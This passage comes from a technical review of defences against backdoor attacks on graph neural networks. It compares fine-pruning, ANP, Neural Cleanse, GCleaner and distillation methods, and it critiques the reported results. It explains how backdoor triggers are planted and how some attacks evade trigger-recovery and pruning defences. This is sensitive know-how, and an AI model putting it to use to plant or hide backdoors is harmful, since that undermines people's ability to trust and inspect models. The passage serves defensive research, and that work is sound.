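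Two papers that propose new attacks tested fine-pruning, which deletes the neurons with the lowest average activity on clean data and then fine-tunes the rest. In *BadImplant* (2026), the defender had 5% to 10% of the data, and the ASR stayed high on five graph datasets while accuracy fell noticeably. In *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies a network that generates molecules, pruning 20% of the neurons reduced the ASR from 100% to 67%. Pruning 30% reduced it to 54% but also lowered the share of valid molecules from 97% to 86%. These results extend the evidence beyond GTA and UGBA, though researchers presenting an attack have little reason to tune the defence against it.

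### Recognising a collapsed model

Some of the networks in the MADE tests had probably collapsed into giving every input the same label, since their accuracy equals one class's share of the test set and their ASR is exactly 100% or 0%.

After fine-tuning on PROTEINS_full, the GCN and the GAT both had an accuracy of 59.64% and an ASR of 100%. According to Zhang and colleagues, PROTEINS has 663 graphs in its larger class and 450 in its smaller one, so the larger class makes up 59.57%. If PROTEINS_full has the same balance and a fifth of it serves as the test set, 133 of 223 test proteins would belong to the larger class, which matches the 59.64% accuracy. Two other defences in the same tests also left a GCN with 59.64% accuracy and an ASR of 100%. All of these networks had almost certainly stopped distinguishing between the classes and labelled every protein as the larger one, so their ASR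 of 100% doesn't show that the backdoor survived.

The problem may affect the undefended networks too. On PROTEINS, the undefended GCN and GraphSAGE each had an accuracy of 66.42% and an ASR of 100%. GCNJaccard, a graph defence in the same tests, had an accuracy of 33.57% and an ASR of 0%. The two accuracies add up to 99.99%, as they would if the undefended networks always chose the larger class and GCNJaccard always chose the smaller. This would require two-thirds of the test proteins to belong to the larger class, which is possible in a small sample. If so, the 100% ASR is poor evidence that the attack worked on the undefended networks, and there may have been no backdoor for ANP to remove.

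Collapse can also make a defence look successful. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the target label is the smaller class, so a network that always predicts the larger class has an ASR of 0%. The GIN fine-tuned on 5% clean data had an accuracy of 59.65%, very close to the larger class's share. It had not collapsed completely, since its ASR was 42.45%, but a strong bias towards the larger class could explain some of its apparent advantage over the GCN and GAT.

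On ENZYMES, fine-tuning reduced GraphSAGE's ASR from 100% to 19.70%, but it also reduced accuracy from 37.50% to 23.50%. Chance accuracy is 16.67%, so the network lost most of its small advantage over guessing.

Two simple checks would settle these cases. The first counts how often the network predicts each class on clean test data. The second measures how many clean inputs from outside the target class receive the target label. A network that has collapsed into the target class gives all of them that label, with or without the trigger. The MADE results include neither check.

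### Why image defences might fail on graphs

Lin and colleagues attribute the poor results to differences between graphs and images. They measured how gradients behave in each. They also listed the sizes of the datasets but did not test how size affects the results, and they ran no separate experiments to test their arguments about irregular structure and edge triggers.

Graphs have no fixed grid, so a trigger has no fixed position. This is a serious obstacle for defences that reconstruct the trigger, such as Neural Cleanse, but fine-tuning and ANP don't use positions. Results on images also provide some evidence against this explanation. Wu and Wang tested ANP on an attack that generates a different trigger for every image, and with 500 clean images the ASR fell from 98.49% to 0.88%. Those triggers were still on a grid, so the result doesn't rule out a problem specific to graphs. A direct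 test would compare ANP on graph triggers in fixed and varying places.

Edge-only triggers can't explain the results in the MADE tests, because GTA and UGBA both give their trigger nodes features as well as edges. An edge-only trigger would escape a defence that inspects node features, but fine-tuning and ANP inspect neither features nor edges.

Dataset size is a stronger candidate, because the graph classification datasets are at most a thirtieth the size of CIFAR-10. Discarding clean examples does more harm in a small dataset, and Lin and colleagues argue that each poisoned example also has more influence. On CIFAR-10, discarding images barely lowers accuracy. In *SCR* (2026), removing every suspicious image and retraining gave 94.61% accuracy and an ASR of 0.54%, compared with 94.97% accuracy after training on entirely clean data.

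Neither fine-tuning nor ANP discards training examples, however. Both depend instead on the defender having enough clean data. Fine-tuning gets steadily worse with less of it, on both CIFAR-10 and PROTEINS, so small graph datasets put it at a disadvantage. ANP still worked with 50 images, fewer than the 60 molecules in 3% of AIDS. But the networks it repaired had been trained on about 45,000 images, and backdoor neurons may be harder to separate from useful ones in a network trained on 1,600 molecules. Applying ANP to a backdoored image classifier trained on 2,000 images would test this, but neither Wu and Wang nor Lin and colleagues did so.

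Size doesn't explain the node classification results either. ANP left a lower ASR on Cora than on PubMed, which has about seven times as many papers. The ASR was still 47% on OGB-arxiv, which is far larger than either.

The gradient comparison is the most direct evidence of a difference between images and graphs. The gradient of a network's output with respect to a pixel or node measures how much a small change there would affect the prediction. Lin and colleagues show a heatmap for a poisoned image with a trigger in the lower right corner, and it is concentrated on that corner. In their plots for poisoned graphs, the gradients of trigger nodes and clean nodes have almost the same distribution, with slightly more large values among the trigger nodes. They suggest that message passing mixes information faster than image convolutions do. That seems plausible for small molecules, where two layers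 can carry a scattered trigger's signal to most of the clean atoms.

The comparison uses one example image and a collection of graphs, and it includes no statistic for how well gradients separate the nodes. It also appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a backdoored GNN's attention maps concentrate heavily on the trigger. Those maps use a different measure, which sums the size of a node's activations and multiplies the total by the node's number of neighbours divided by the highest number in the graph. With equal activations, a node with six neighbours therefore scores twice as high as one with three. A dense trigger would stand out on such a map because of its edges alone, so both findings could be correct.

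Even if gradients can't locate trigger nodes, this doesn't explain why ANP failed, because ANP uses gradients to measure the effect of changing neurons, not nodes. The finding matters more for image defences that locate the trigger in an input and mask it. To explain ANP's failure, researchers would need to know whether a backdoored GNN is unusually sensitive to changes in its neurons, as a backdoored image network is. Lin and colleagues don't report testing this.

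### Whether the baselines had a fair test

ANP depends heavily on its settings. On ResNet-18 with 500 images, a budget of ε = 0.4 reduced Blend's ASR to 0.46%, but a budget of 0.1 left ASR at 65.19%, with an accuracy of 93.62%. On MobileNet-V2, a smaller image network, Wu and Wang had to halve the budget of 0.4 before the method would converge. For large models that handle both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used a budget of 0.012 and raised the pruning threshold from 0.2 to 0.5.

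A GNN may need different settings again. In graph classification, ANP left accuracy intact and the ASR unchanged, as would happen if the budget were too small and the method deleted few neurons or the wrong ones. Lin and colleagues don't state the budget, the threshold, the amount of clean data or the number of neurons they deleted.

Batch normalisation can cause a similar failure. This layer rescales a neuron's output to a standard mean and spread, so if ANP increases the neuron's weights and bias by the same percentage, the layer cancels the change. Wu and Wang avoid this by perturbing the layer's scale and shift instead. If a GNN has batch normalisation and the defender omits this step, ANP can miss sensitive neurons. Yisen Wang co-wrote both the ANP and MADE papers, which makes a basic mistake less likely, but readers can't check the setup.

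Fine-tuning had a different disadvantage. Lin and colleagues ran it on the subset that MADE's own procedure had picked out as clean, rather than on a random sample of clean graphs. This subset consists of the training examples with the highest loss after a short warm-up. Training on these hard and possibly poisoned examples could explain part of the drop in accuracy, including the collapse on PROTEINS_full. The PROTEINS test by Zhang and colleagues used clean data directly, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning struggles on graphs.

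With only one attack per task, it is also unclear whether ANP worked better in node classification because of the task, the datasets or the attack. Edge dropout, which deletes edges at random, left the ASR at 98% or more in graph classification but reduced it to between 20% and 49% in node classification, where it beat ANP on Cora, PubMed and OGB-arxiv. UGBA's triggers are connected to their target nodes by added edges, so they may be easier to disrupt than GTA's, and ANP's partial success may be due more to UGBA than to node classification. Testing several attacks on each task, with a range of ANP budgets and a count of the deleted neurons, would show whether backdoored GNNs lack the sensitive neurons that ANP relies on or whether ANP failed to find them.

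## Recovering the trigger from a backdoored model

Unlike fine-tuning and ANP, trigger recovery first searches for the trigger, then trains the model to ignore it. On images, this can remove backdoors that fine-tuning leaves almost intact. GCleaner had to replace most of the search to make it work on graphs, and it is less clear that the trigger it finds is the attacker's.

### Neural Cleanse on images

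The best-known recovery method for images comes from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). They reason that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut, because one small patch sends any image to the target label. Sending every image to some other label should take a much larger change:

$$\delta_t \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i$$

Here δ_i is the smallest change that makes the model give label i to images from all the other classes, t is the target label, and |T_t| is the size of the attacker's trigger.

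To estimate δ for one label, the defender optimises a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, and the pattern has a colour for each. An image x becomes:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta$$

A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel and a value of 0 leaves it alone. The search then solves:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

The first term is low when the model f gives the chosen label y_t to the altered images. The second term is the sum of the mask values, so it is lower for smaller patches. The algorithm adjusts λ during optimisation so that f gives the chosen label to more than 99% of the altered images.

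The defender repeats this for every label and looks for an unusually small mask. A mask's anomaly index is its distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. Suppose five labels have masks of size 12, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The median size is 75 and the median distance is 5, so the first label has an index of 63/7.41, or 8.5, which is above the threshold of 2. The last label is also just above the threshold, but the defender ignores that label because its mask is unusually large.

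All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested had an index above 3, while the clean versions were below 2. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method also wrongly flagged 23 clean labels.

The recovered patches can be close to the originals. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker's trigger was a 16-pixel white square in one corner, and the search found a mask of size 12 in the same corner. Wang and colleagues added the recovered patches to a fifth of a small clean training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on the sample for one epoch. In four models with BadNets backdoors, the ASR fell from at least 97% to between 0.14% and 6.70%. The same training without the patches left the ASR above 93%.

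The method struggles when a trigger is large or changes between images. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, detection failed when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) passed the test by making a different trigger for every image, so no single small patch worked on all of them. For the backdoor in *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which responds to a combination of parts, the standard search found large masks that could force almost any label. Limiting the mask to 2% of the pixels produced patches that didn't work. The search also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that it can therefore miss triggers such as a change of image style.

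### What blocks the search on a graph

The mask works because every image has the same layout. On MNIST, the mask has 28 × 28 = 784 values, one for each pixel position. Some versions also take neighbouring pixels into account. For example, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which runs Neural Cleanse against a new image attack, adds a penalty that favours smooth masks.

Unlike images, molecules have no fixed layout. A mask over the possible bonds would need 120 values for a molecule of 16 atoms but only 28 for a molecule of eight, and atom 5 in one doesn't correspond to any particular atom in the other. The attacker may also put the trigger in a different place in each molecule. In the random-subgraph attack, Zhang and colleagues also match the chosen nodes to the trigger's nodes at random.

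Edges cause the same difficulty for the defender as for UGBA. A mask can replace 40% of a pixel's colour, but a bond must be either present or absent, so rounding may destroy a trigger found with fractional bonds. For example, if three trigger atoms have bonds of 0.45 to each other, rounding removes all three bonds.

The effect of a graph trigger also depends on where the trigger attaches. In a GCN, a trigger node with d = 4 passes 1/√(4 × 3), or 0.29, of its value to a neighbour with d = 3, but only 1/√(4 × 7), or 0.19, to one with d = 7.

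"Graph Backdoor", the paper that introduced GTA, adapts Neural Cleanse to graphs despite these obstacles. It measures a trigger's size by how much the trigger changes the features and connections of the nodes it replaces, and it searches each graph for the place where the least change is needed. When the attack used one trigger for every graph, reaching the target class took noticeably less change than reaching the other class. With GTA, the amounts of change looked much like those in a clean model, even when the search could fit a different trigger to each graph. The paper suggests that each graph had its own shortcut to the target class.

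Many graph datasets also have too few labels for the outlier test. With two labels, as in the AIDS dataset, both masks are equally far from the median, so both have an anomaly index of 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, however small one mask is.

### Choosing the location with GNNExplainer

To choose a location, GCleaner runs GNNExplainer, the tool that explanation-based attacks use for the same purpose. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, compute the tool's edge mask by giving every edge an adjustable score M and solving:

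$$\min_M \; -\log P\left(Y = y \mid A \odot s(M),\, X\right)$$

Here y is the label the model predicted, A is the adjacency matrix, X is the node feature matrix, and s is a function that turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1. The loss is low if the model still predicts y from the weighted edges. A penalty on the sum of the weights keeps the explanation small, since otherwise GNNExplainer could keep every edge. GNNExplainer then discards the edges with low weights.

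GCleaner needs a score for each node, which this procedure doesn't directly provide. According to *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024), choosing the important edges also identifies the important nodes, which are the ones at the ends of those edges. But ranking all the nodes requires a rule for combining edge weights, and the GCleaner paper doesn't give one.

Whether we add or average the edge weights at each node can change which nodes score lowest. Suppose a chain A–B–C–D has edge weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If we add them, the two lowest nodes are D with 0.3 and A with 0.5. If we average them, the two lowest are D with 0.3 and C with 0.35.

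GCleaner replaces the n least important nodes with its own trigger. In the GCleaner paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that this preserves the evidence for the correct label, so a trigger that still changes the prediction must outweigh that evidence, as the attacker's trigger does.

### Generating a trigger without knowing the target label

Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger separately for each label, but GCleaner runs only one search because it looks for a trigger that makes the model produce similar outputs for different graphs. Zhang and colleagues base this approach on the following measurements of how similar the model's outputs are.

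| Attack | Similarity without the trigger | Similarity with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Random subgraphs | 0.498 | 0.874 |
| GTA | 0.471 | 0.793 |
| Explanation-based placement | 0.425 | 0.914 |
| Motifs | 0.417 | 0.875 |

Adding a trigger to the inputs of the clean model, which serves as a control, raised the similarity by only 0.043, compared with 0.322 for GTA. Most of the increase therefore comes from the backdoor rather than from the graphs sharing a subgraph.

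To build a trigger, GCleaner feeds the features of the nodes it will replace into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network with no message passing. Two learned matrices turn the result into the trigger's features and edges:

$$X_t = W_f \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_i), \qquad A_t = W_a \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

Like UGBA, GCleaner rounds edge values to 0 or 1 only when it runs the model. With a cutoff of 0.5, a value of 0.62 counts as an edge, but the edge disappears if later adjustments lower the value to 0.48.

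GCleaner then inserts triggers into a batch of clean graphs, runs the backdoored model on them and compares the outputs in pairs. It adjusts the generator to make the outputs more alike, while keeping the backdoored model fixed. The generator trains for 20 epochs by default.

The printed equations would do the opposite. They define the similarity term and the training objective as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{p,q} = -\cos\left(F(G'_p),\, F(G'_q)\right)$$

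$$\min_{\theta_g} \sum_{p \in B}\sum_{q \in B} \max\left(0,\; T - \mathcal{L}_{p,q}\right)$$

G′_p and G′_q are two graphs with the recovered trigger, F is the backdoored model, B is the batch, θ_g is the generator's weights, and T is a similarity threshold. Because 𝓛 is the negative cosine, T − 𝓛 equals T + cos. If T is 0.8, a pair with similarity 0.9 has a loss of 1.7 and a pair with similarity 0.1 has a loss of 0.9, so minimising the loss would push the outputs apart.

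The second equation should probably have T + 𝓛, which equals T − cos and gives the two pairs losses of 0 and 0.7. The first equation seems to be correct, because the paper's objective for an attacker who tries to evade the search also requires 𝓛 to be the negative cosine. The code presumably has the right sign, because the recovered triggers make the model give nearly every graph the same label, which would be unlikely if the generator pushed outputs apart.

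The equations are also inconsistent about whether the trigger is universal. The generator's formula depends on each graph's node features, so different graphs can get different triggers, but the full similarity formula uses the same trigger t for both graphs. A generator that adapts to each graph may imitate GTA better, but it can also more easily find changes unrelated to the backdoor.

The number of nodes in the recovered trigger is fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues argue that this number is unimportant because message passing gathers the trigger's signal onto one critical node, but their test on the AIDS dataset contradicts this. Against random subgraphs, unlearning with a one-node recovered trigger left an attack success rate of 23.13%. Larger recovered triggers removed more of the backdoor but reduced clean accuracy, from 97.82% with one node to 80.64% with the largest trigger.

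### How well the recovered triggers work

Zhang and colleagues compared GNNExplainer with two other explanation tools, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, and with random placement. Each cell in the table gives three figures: the similarity between the model's features for the recovered and original triggers, the recovered trigger's ASR, and the attack's ASR after unlearning. GNNExplainer's ASR figures after unlearning match the paper's main results on AIDS, so this test almost certainly used the same dataset.

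| Attack | Random placement | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraphs | 0.685 / 95.76% / 15.25% | 0.625 / 98.35% / 6.64% | 0.691 / 100% / 5.93% | 0.634 / 87.42% / 7.32% |
| GTA | 0.814 / 100% / 17.54% | 0.624 / 100% / 2.04% | 0.557 / 100% / 7.02% | 0.659 / 98.17% / 2.18% |
| Explanation-based | 0.761 / 88.63% / 19.14% | 0.687 / 97.73% / 6.81% | 0.728 / 97.74% / 4.39% | 0.713 / 91.35% / 4.50% |
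| Motifs | 0.564 / 82.20% / 30.78% | 0.636 / 79.66% / 4.08% | 0.603 / 93.22% / 5.13% | 0.602 / 94.08% / 3.18% |

Random placement produced triggers with an attack success rate of 82% to 100%, but after unlearning with them, the original attack still succeeded 15% to 31% of the time. Using GNNExplainer to place the trigger lowered this to 2% to 7%, and the other two tools gave similar results.

Similarity to the original trigger doesn't explain the difference. It averaged 0.71 for random placement and 0.64 for GNNExplainer, so the triggers that worked worse for unlearning were slightly closer to the originals. The recovered trigger's ASR is also a poor guide to how well unlearning works. Against GTA, random placement gave a trigger with an ASR of 100%, but unlearning with it left an ASR of 17.54%. Against motifs, GNNExplainer's trigger reached only 79.66%, yet unlearning with it left 4.08%.

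Zhang and colleagues suggest that random placement can find a naturally occurring change that alters predictions but isn't the backdoor. Random placement also sometimes deletes important nodes, which could change a prediction even if the inserted trigger is weak. Unlearning with such examples would teach the model to classify graphs with important nodes missing and do less to erase its response to the trigger. Placing triggers on the most important nodes would test this explanation, but the comparison doesn't include that case.

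### A trigger or a universal perturbation

A universal perturbation is a change that pushes most inputs towards the same wrong label. Clean models can have them, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest universal perturbation. The method relies on the assumption that backdoor triggers are smaller than the universal perturbations in clean models.

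GCleaner has no equivalent test. It fixes the number of trigger nodes in advance, so trigger sizes can't be compared between labels. Its loss is also low for any trigger that makes the outputs similar, whichever label they receive. In the AIDS tests the target label is the larger class, so a change that only makes the model predict its most common answer would look like a successful trigger.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the defence on models trained on the AIDS dataset, using clean graphs from other datasets, including networks of scientific collaborators. The attack success rate still fell to between 9% and 13%. They concluded that trigger recovery essentially finds a universal perturbation, and that unlearning makes the model robust to it. The similarity scores are consistent with this. Graphs with the attacker's triggers had a similarity of 0.79 to 0.91 with each other, but triggers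 recovered with the explanation tools had a similarity of only 0.56 to 0.73 to the originals. If the two measurements are comparable, the recovered triggers affect the model in a related but different way.

An inexact trigger can still work for unlearning. Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on a face recognition model whose trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 311 in a different place. Unlearning with the recovered trigger reduced the original trigger's ASR from 99.90% to 3.70%, though training on clean images alone reduced it to 10.91%. On graphs, unlearning removed most of the backdoor even with the triggers from random placement.

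A defender can test only the trigger they have recovered, so they may think a backdoor is mostly gone when the original trigger still works. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer of the same face recognition model, the recovered trigger's ASR fell to 10.1%, but the original's was still 87.3%.

Running GCleaner's search on a clean GNN would show how much its triggers depend on a backdoor. If the triggers found in the clean model also sent 80% to 100% of graphs to one label, we could learn little about the attack from their high ASR. Zhang and colleagues don't report this control. Inspecting the recovered trigger by eye is unlikely to help either, because a graph trigger can be sparse or dense, as *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability* (2022) points out.

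That paper's own defence looks for the trigger in a suspicious input by using an explanation tool to find the most influential subgraph, which it then deletes. *DMGNN* (2024) searches for the part of a poisoned graph whose removal restores the original label. Both methods can find the attacker's actual trigger, but they need a graph that contains it, and GCleaner's defender has only clean graphs.

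## Erasing the backdoor with a teacher model

After recovering a trigger, GCleaner must train the model to ignore it. Neural Cleanse does this by training on triggered images with their correct labels. GCleaner uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy another (the teacher). This approach comes from an image defence that does not involve recovering the trigger. A second graph method, GraphNAD, follows that defence more closely.

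### Neural attention distillation on images

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tune a copy of the backdoored model on a small set of clean images. This copy then serves as a fixed teacher for the original backdoored model, the student. The student trains on the same images, learning to label them correctly and to match the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows where in an image a layer responds most strongly. A convolutional layer produces C channels, each a grid of H × W values. Neural attention distillation (NAD) squares the values and adds up the channels, which leaves a single grid:

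$$\mathcal{A}(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

It then scales each map to length 1, so that only the pattern matters, and adds the distance between the two maps to the student's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{CE} + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l)\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l)\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here ℓ_CE is the usual classification loss, F_T and F_S are the outputs of layer l in the teacher and the student, and β sets the weight of the maps.

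Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, with 5% of the training data as the clean set. The average ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, while accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 37.36%. With only 1% of the data, NAD left an ASR of 35.93%.

Against one clean-label attack, NAD did better than training with the attacker's real trigger and correct labels, even though NAD works without knowing the trigger. It left an ASR of 9.18%, compared with 25.23%.

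Adding up the channels was essential. When the student matched the teacher's channels one by one, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% when it matched attention maps. Backdoor neurons barely respond to clean images, so their outputs in the two networks are already similar and matching them individually corrects little. Li and colleagues argue that a summed map mixes these neurons with active ones, which gives them a gradient as well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the square of a neuron's output has zero gradient when the output is exactly zero.

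The student can end up cleaner than its teacher, but long training undoes this. Over 20 epochs, the student began to copy the partly purified teacher too closely. Li and colleagues recommend stopping when validation accuracy levels off, at around epoch 5. They also chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. In practice, they advise raising β until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level.

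### From pixels to nodes

In the GraphNAD paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that these maps don't suit graphs because they ignore edges. This doesn't matter on a grid, where every position away from the border has the same number of neighbours. In a molecule, one atom may have a single bond and another four, but a sum over channels gives both the same attention if their activations are the same size.

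The calculation doesn't need a grid, though. A GNN layer produces C values for each node, and summing them gives one value per node. The number of nodes varies between graphs, but the teacher and the student always receive the same graph, so their maps cover the same nodes. A defender could therefore run NAD on a GNN without changing the method.

Zhang and colleagues didn't report that test. Their plain distillation baseline matches the GNN's intermediate representations directly. They ran it alongside fine-tuning in the PROTEINS test against GTA described earlier, where the undefended networks had an ASR of about 94% and an accuracy of about 74%. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

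| Clean data | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.47 / 68.44 | 79.46 / 68.29 | 41.08 / 62.66 |
| 10% | 69.58 / 73.16 | 52.02 / 69.86 | 30.87 / 63.28 |
| 15% | 47.70 / 69.74 | 31.58 / 71.53 | 23.44 / 72.76 |
| 20% | 59.21 / 71.84 | 23.49 / 73.84 | 20.95 / 69.06 |

The ASR was lower than after fine-tuning in every case, by about 10 points on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation needs at least 15% clean data to bring the ASR down to 25%. With 15% clean data, only the GIN had reached that level. The GAT needed 20%, and the GCN's ASR never fell below 47%.

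These results show that matching raw representations works poorly on graphs, as Li and colleagues had already found on images. They don't show that image attention maps fail on graphs.

### GCleaner's loss, term by term

GCleaner's teacher is also a copy of the backdoored model, fine-tuned on clean data. But GCleaner's student sees each clean graph G twice, once as it is and once with the recovered trigger inserted (G′). The teacher sees only G, so whatever is left of its own backdoor should stay inactive. Zhang and colleagues write the main loss as:

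$$\mathcal{L}_{unlearn} = \left\|F_S(G') - F_S(G)\right\|_2^2 + \left\|F_S(G) - F_T(G)\right\|_2^2$$

F_S and F_T are the student's and teacher's logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

The first term is small when the student gives the same output with and without the trigger. Zhang and colleagues write that the two outputs "push each other", but their formula minimises a squared distance, which pulls the outputs together. The formula must be correct, because pushing them apart would strengthen the backdoor.

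The second term keeps the student's clean outputs close to the teacher's. An example with invented logits shows why GCleaner needs this term. Suppose the teacher's logits for an active molecule are 2.5 for "active" and −0.5 for "inactive", the target label.

| Student | Logits for G′ | Logits for G | First term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (−1, 3) | (2, 0) | 18 | 0.5 |
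| Both outputs meet in the middle | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 8 |
| After successful unlearning | (1.8, 0.2) | (2.3, −0.3) | 0.5 | 0.08 |

In the second row, the student satisfies the first term perfectly by getting the clean molecule wrong as well. The second term rules this out.

A third term compares heat maps from Grad-CAM, a tool that researchers first used to show which parts of an image a network relies on. For a class c, it works out how much each feature k at layer l matters, then applies these weights to every node:

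$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial h_{v,k}}, \qquad \mathrm{heat}(v) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,h_{v,k}\Big)$$

N is the number of nodes, s_c is the score for class c, h_{v,k} is the value of feature k at node v in layer l, and w_k is that feature's weight. GCleaner computes the student's heat maps for G′ and G after every layer and adds the distance between them, multiplied by a weight λ. The maps have the same length because the trigger replaces existing nodes. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which class c is, and they give the default λ as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another.

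In the invented example, suppose the molecule has three atoms and the trigger replaces the third. The heat map is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1) for the clean molecule and (0.1, 0.1, 1.2) for the triggered one. The distance between the maps is √(0.49 + 0.25 + 1.21), or about 1.40, so with λ = 0.5 and one layer the third term adds 0.70. To reduce this term, the network has to base its answer on the first two atoms again.

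### What GCleaner achieved

The main experiments used a GIN, four datasets and four attacks, with 3% of the data as the clean set. GCleaner reduced the ASR from between 77% and 100% to below 7% in all 16 tests. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average and by 2.7 at most, and in one test it rose slightly.

Zhang and colleagues compared GCleaner with Prune, which removes edges between dissimilar nodes, and randomised smoothing, which uses random samples of the graph. The table gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, averaged over the four attacks.

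| Dataset | No defence | Prune | Smoothing | GCleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 85.2 / 68.9 | 31.2 / 60.5 | 29.3 / 65.7 | 1.1 / 67.8 |
| COLLAB | 80.4 / 79.2 | 36.0 / 67.5 | 36.3 / 72.7 | 3.2 / 77.9 |
| AIDS | 96.9 / 96.9 | 86.6 / 85.8 | 64.9 / 90.4 | 4.9 / 95.4 |
| Fingerprint | 97.8 / 60.9 | 37.7 / 50.1 | 69.1 / 53.7 | 5.5 / 59.8 |

Prune is a weak opponent on AIDS. It assumes that connected nodes are similar, but molecules are full of bonds between different elements.

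The AIDS results are the most convincing, because the target label there is the larger class and accuracy stayed above 94%. On Bitcoin, always choosing the larger class would be right for 72% of the graphs, which is more accurate than even the undefended networks. The target there is the smaller class, so a network that predicted the larger class more often would have a low ASR even if it hadn't unlearned the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues report that unlearning somewhat reduced accuracy on the target class, but they don't give the size of the drop for each dataset.

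The method also kept the ASR below 10% on all four datasets with a clean set of only 1%, which is 20 molecules for AIDS. When the clean graphs came from another dataset, the ASR on AIDS was 9% to 13%, and accuracy fell to between 88% and 93%. One of these substitute datasets, COLLAB, has three classes while AIDS has two, so it is unclear how the researchers fine-tuned the teacher in that test.

The unlearning is surprisingly fast. A clean set of 60 molecules fits into one batch of 64, so the 30 epochs of training amount to 30 updates. Zhang and colleagues say that about 10 epochs are usually enough. If so, ten updates at a learning rate of 0.001 erased a backdoor that had an ASR above 95%.

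They also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributes. These results are for the random-subgraph attack on AIDS.

| Terms in the loss | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 95.84% | 97.14% |
| First | 9.74% | 79.12% |
| First and second | 13.01% | 92.41% |
| All three | 6.64% | 95.37% |

The first term does most of the unlearning but badly damages the model. Accuracy falls to 79.12%, close to the larger class's 80% share of the data, but the model isn't predicting that class for every input, since its ASR would then be 100%. The second term recovers most of the accuracy but restores a little of the backdoor. Adding the heat maps improves both accuracy and ASR.

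The heat maps helped against all four attacks. They lowered the ASR from 5–18% to 2–7% and raised accuracy from 89–92% to 95–96%.

### Why heat maps help when gradients can't find the trigger

Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that gradient-based maps precisely reveal which parts of the input the model relies on. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the plots by Lin and colleagues, in which trigger nodes and clean nodes had almost the same gradients.

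Grad-CAM averages the gradient of each feature over all the nodes, so every node gets the same weights. Differences in the heat map therefore come from the nodes' activations, not their gradients. If a feature has an average gradient of 0.5 and its value is 0.2 at one node and 2 at another, the heat is 0.1 at the first and 1.0 at the second, even if the gradients at the two nodes are identical.

GCleaner inserts a recovered trigger itself, so it also doesn't need to find it. It only has to compare maps of the same graph with and without the trigger, and reduce any difference between them. A map can be good enough for this even if it would be useless for picking out trigger nodes in an unfamiliar graph. Comparing the maps after every layer may also help, because after the first layer the trigger's signal has reached only its immediate neighbours.

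Zhang and colleagues tried other explanation tools in place of Grad-CAM. GNNExplainer, which doesn't use the gradients of node features as Grad-CAM does, raised the ASR for two attacks and lowered it for the other two. Integrated gradients, another gradient-based tool, lowered the ASR for all four. For the random-subgraph attack, the ASR was 16.95% with GNNExplainer, 6.78% with integrated gradients and 6.64% with Grad-CAM.

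This suggests that the choice of map matters, but the researchers also credit GCleaner's use of several layers, and they don't test the effect of this separately. Matching the node activations at each layer, without gradients, would be a useful control. If it worked equally well, the heat maps would be helping by constraining the intermediate layers, and the gradients would add little.

### GraphNAD's attention maps

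GraphNAD returns to NAD's original plan, in which the student sees only clean data and nobody recovers a trigger. Zhang and colleagues bring edges into the attention map through the neighbour weighting mentioned earlier. The attention on node v is:

$$a_v = \frac{\deg(v)}{\max_u \deg(u)}\,\sum_{k} |h_{v,k}|^p$$

Here deg(v) is the number of neighbours of v, and p is usually 2. The rest of the comparison is the same as in NAD.

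The weighting can change which node has the highest value in the map. In the four-node graph from the first section, A is connected to B, C and D. If the sums of squared activations for A, B, C and D are 2, 1, 1 and 3, D has the highest value before weighting. After weighting, A stays at 2 and D drops to 1, because A has three neighbours and D has one. A trigger node with a single edge, like D, would therefore count for less than it does in NAD. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the map with an unweighted one, so their results don't show whether the weighting helps.

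### Relations between layers

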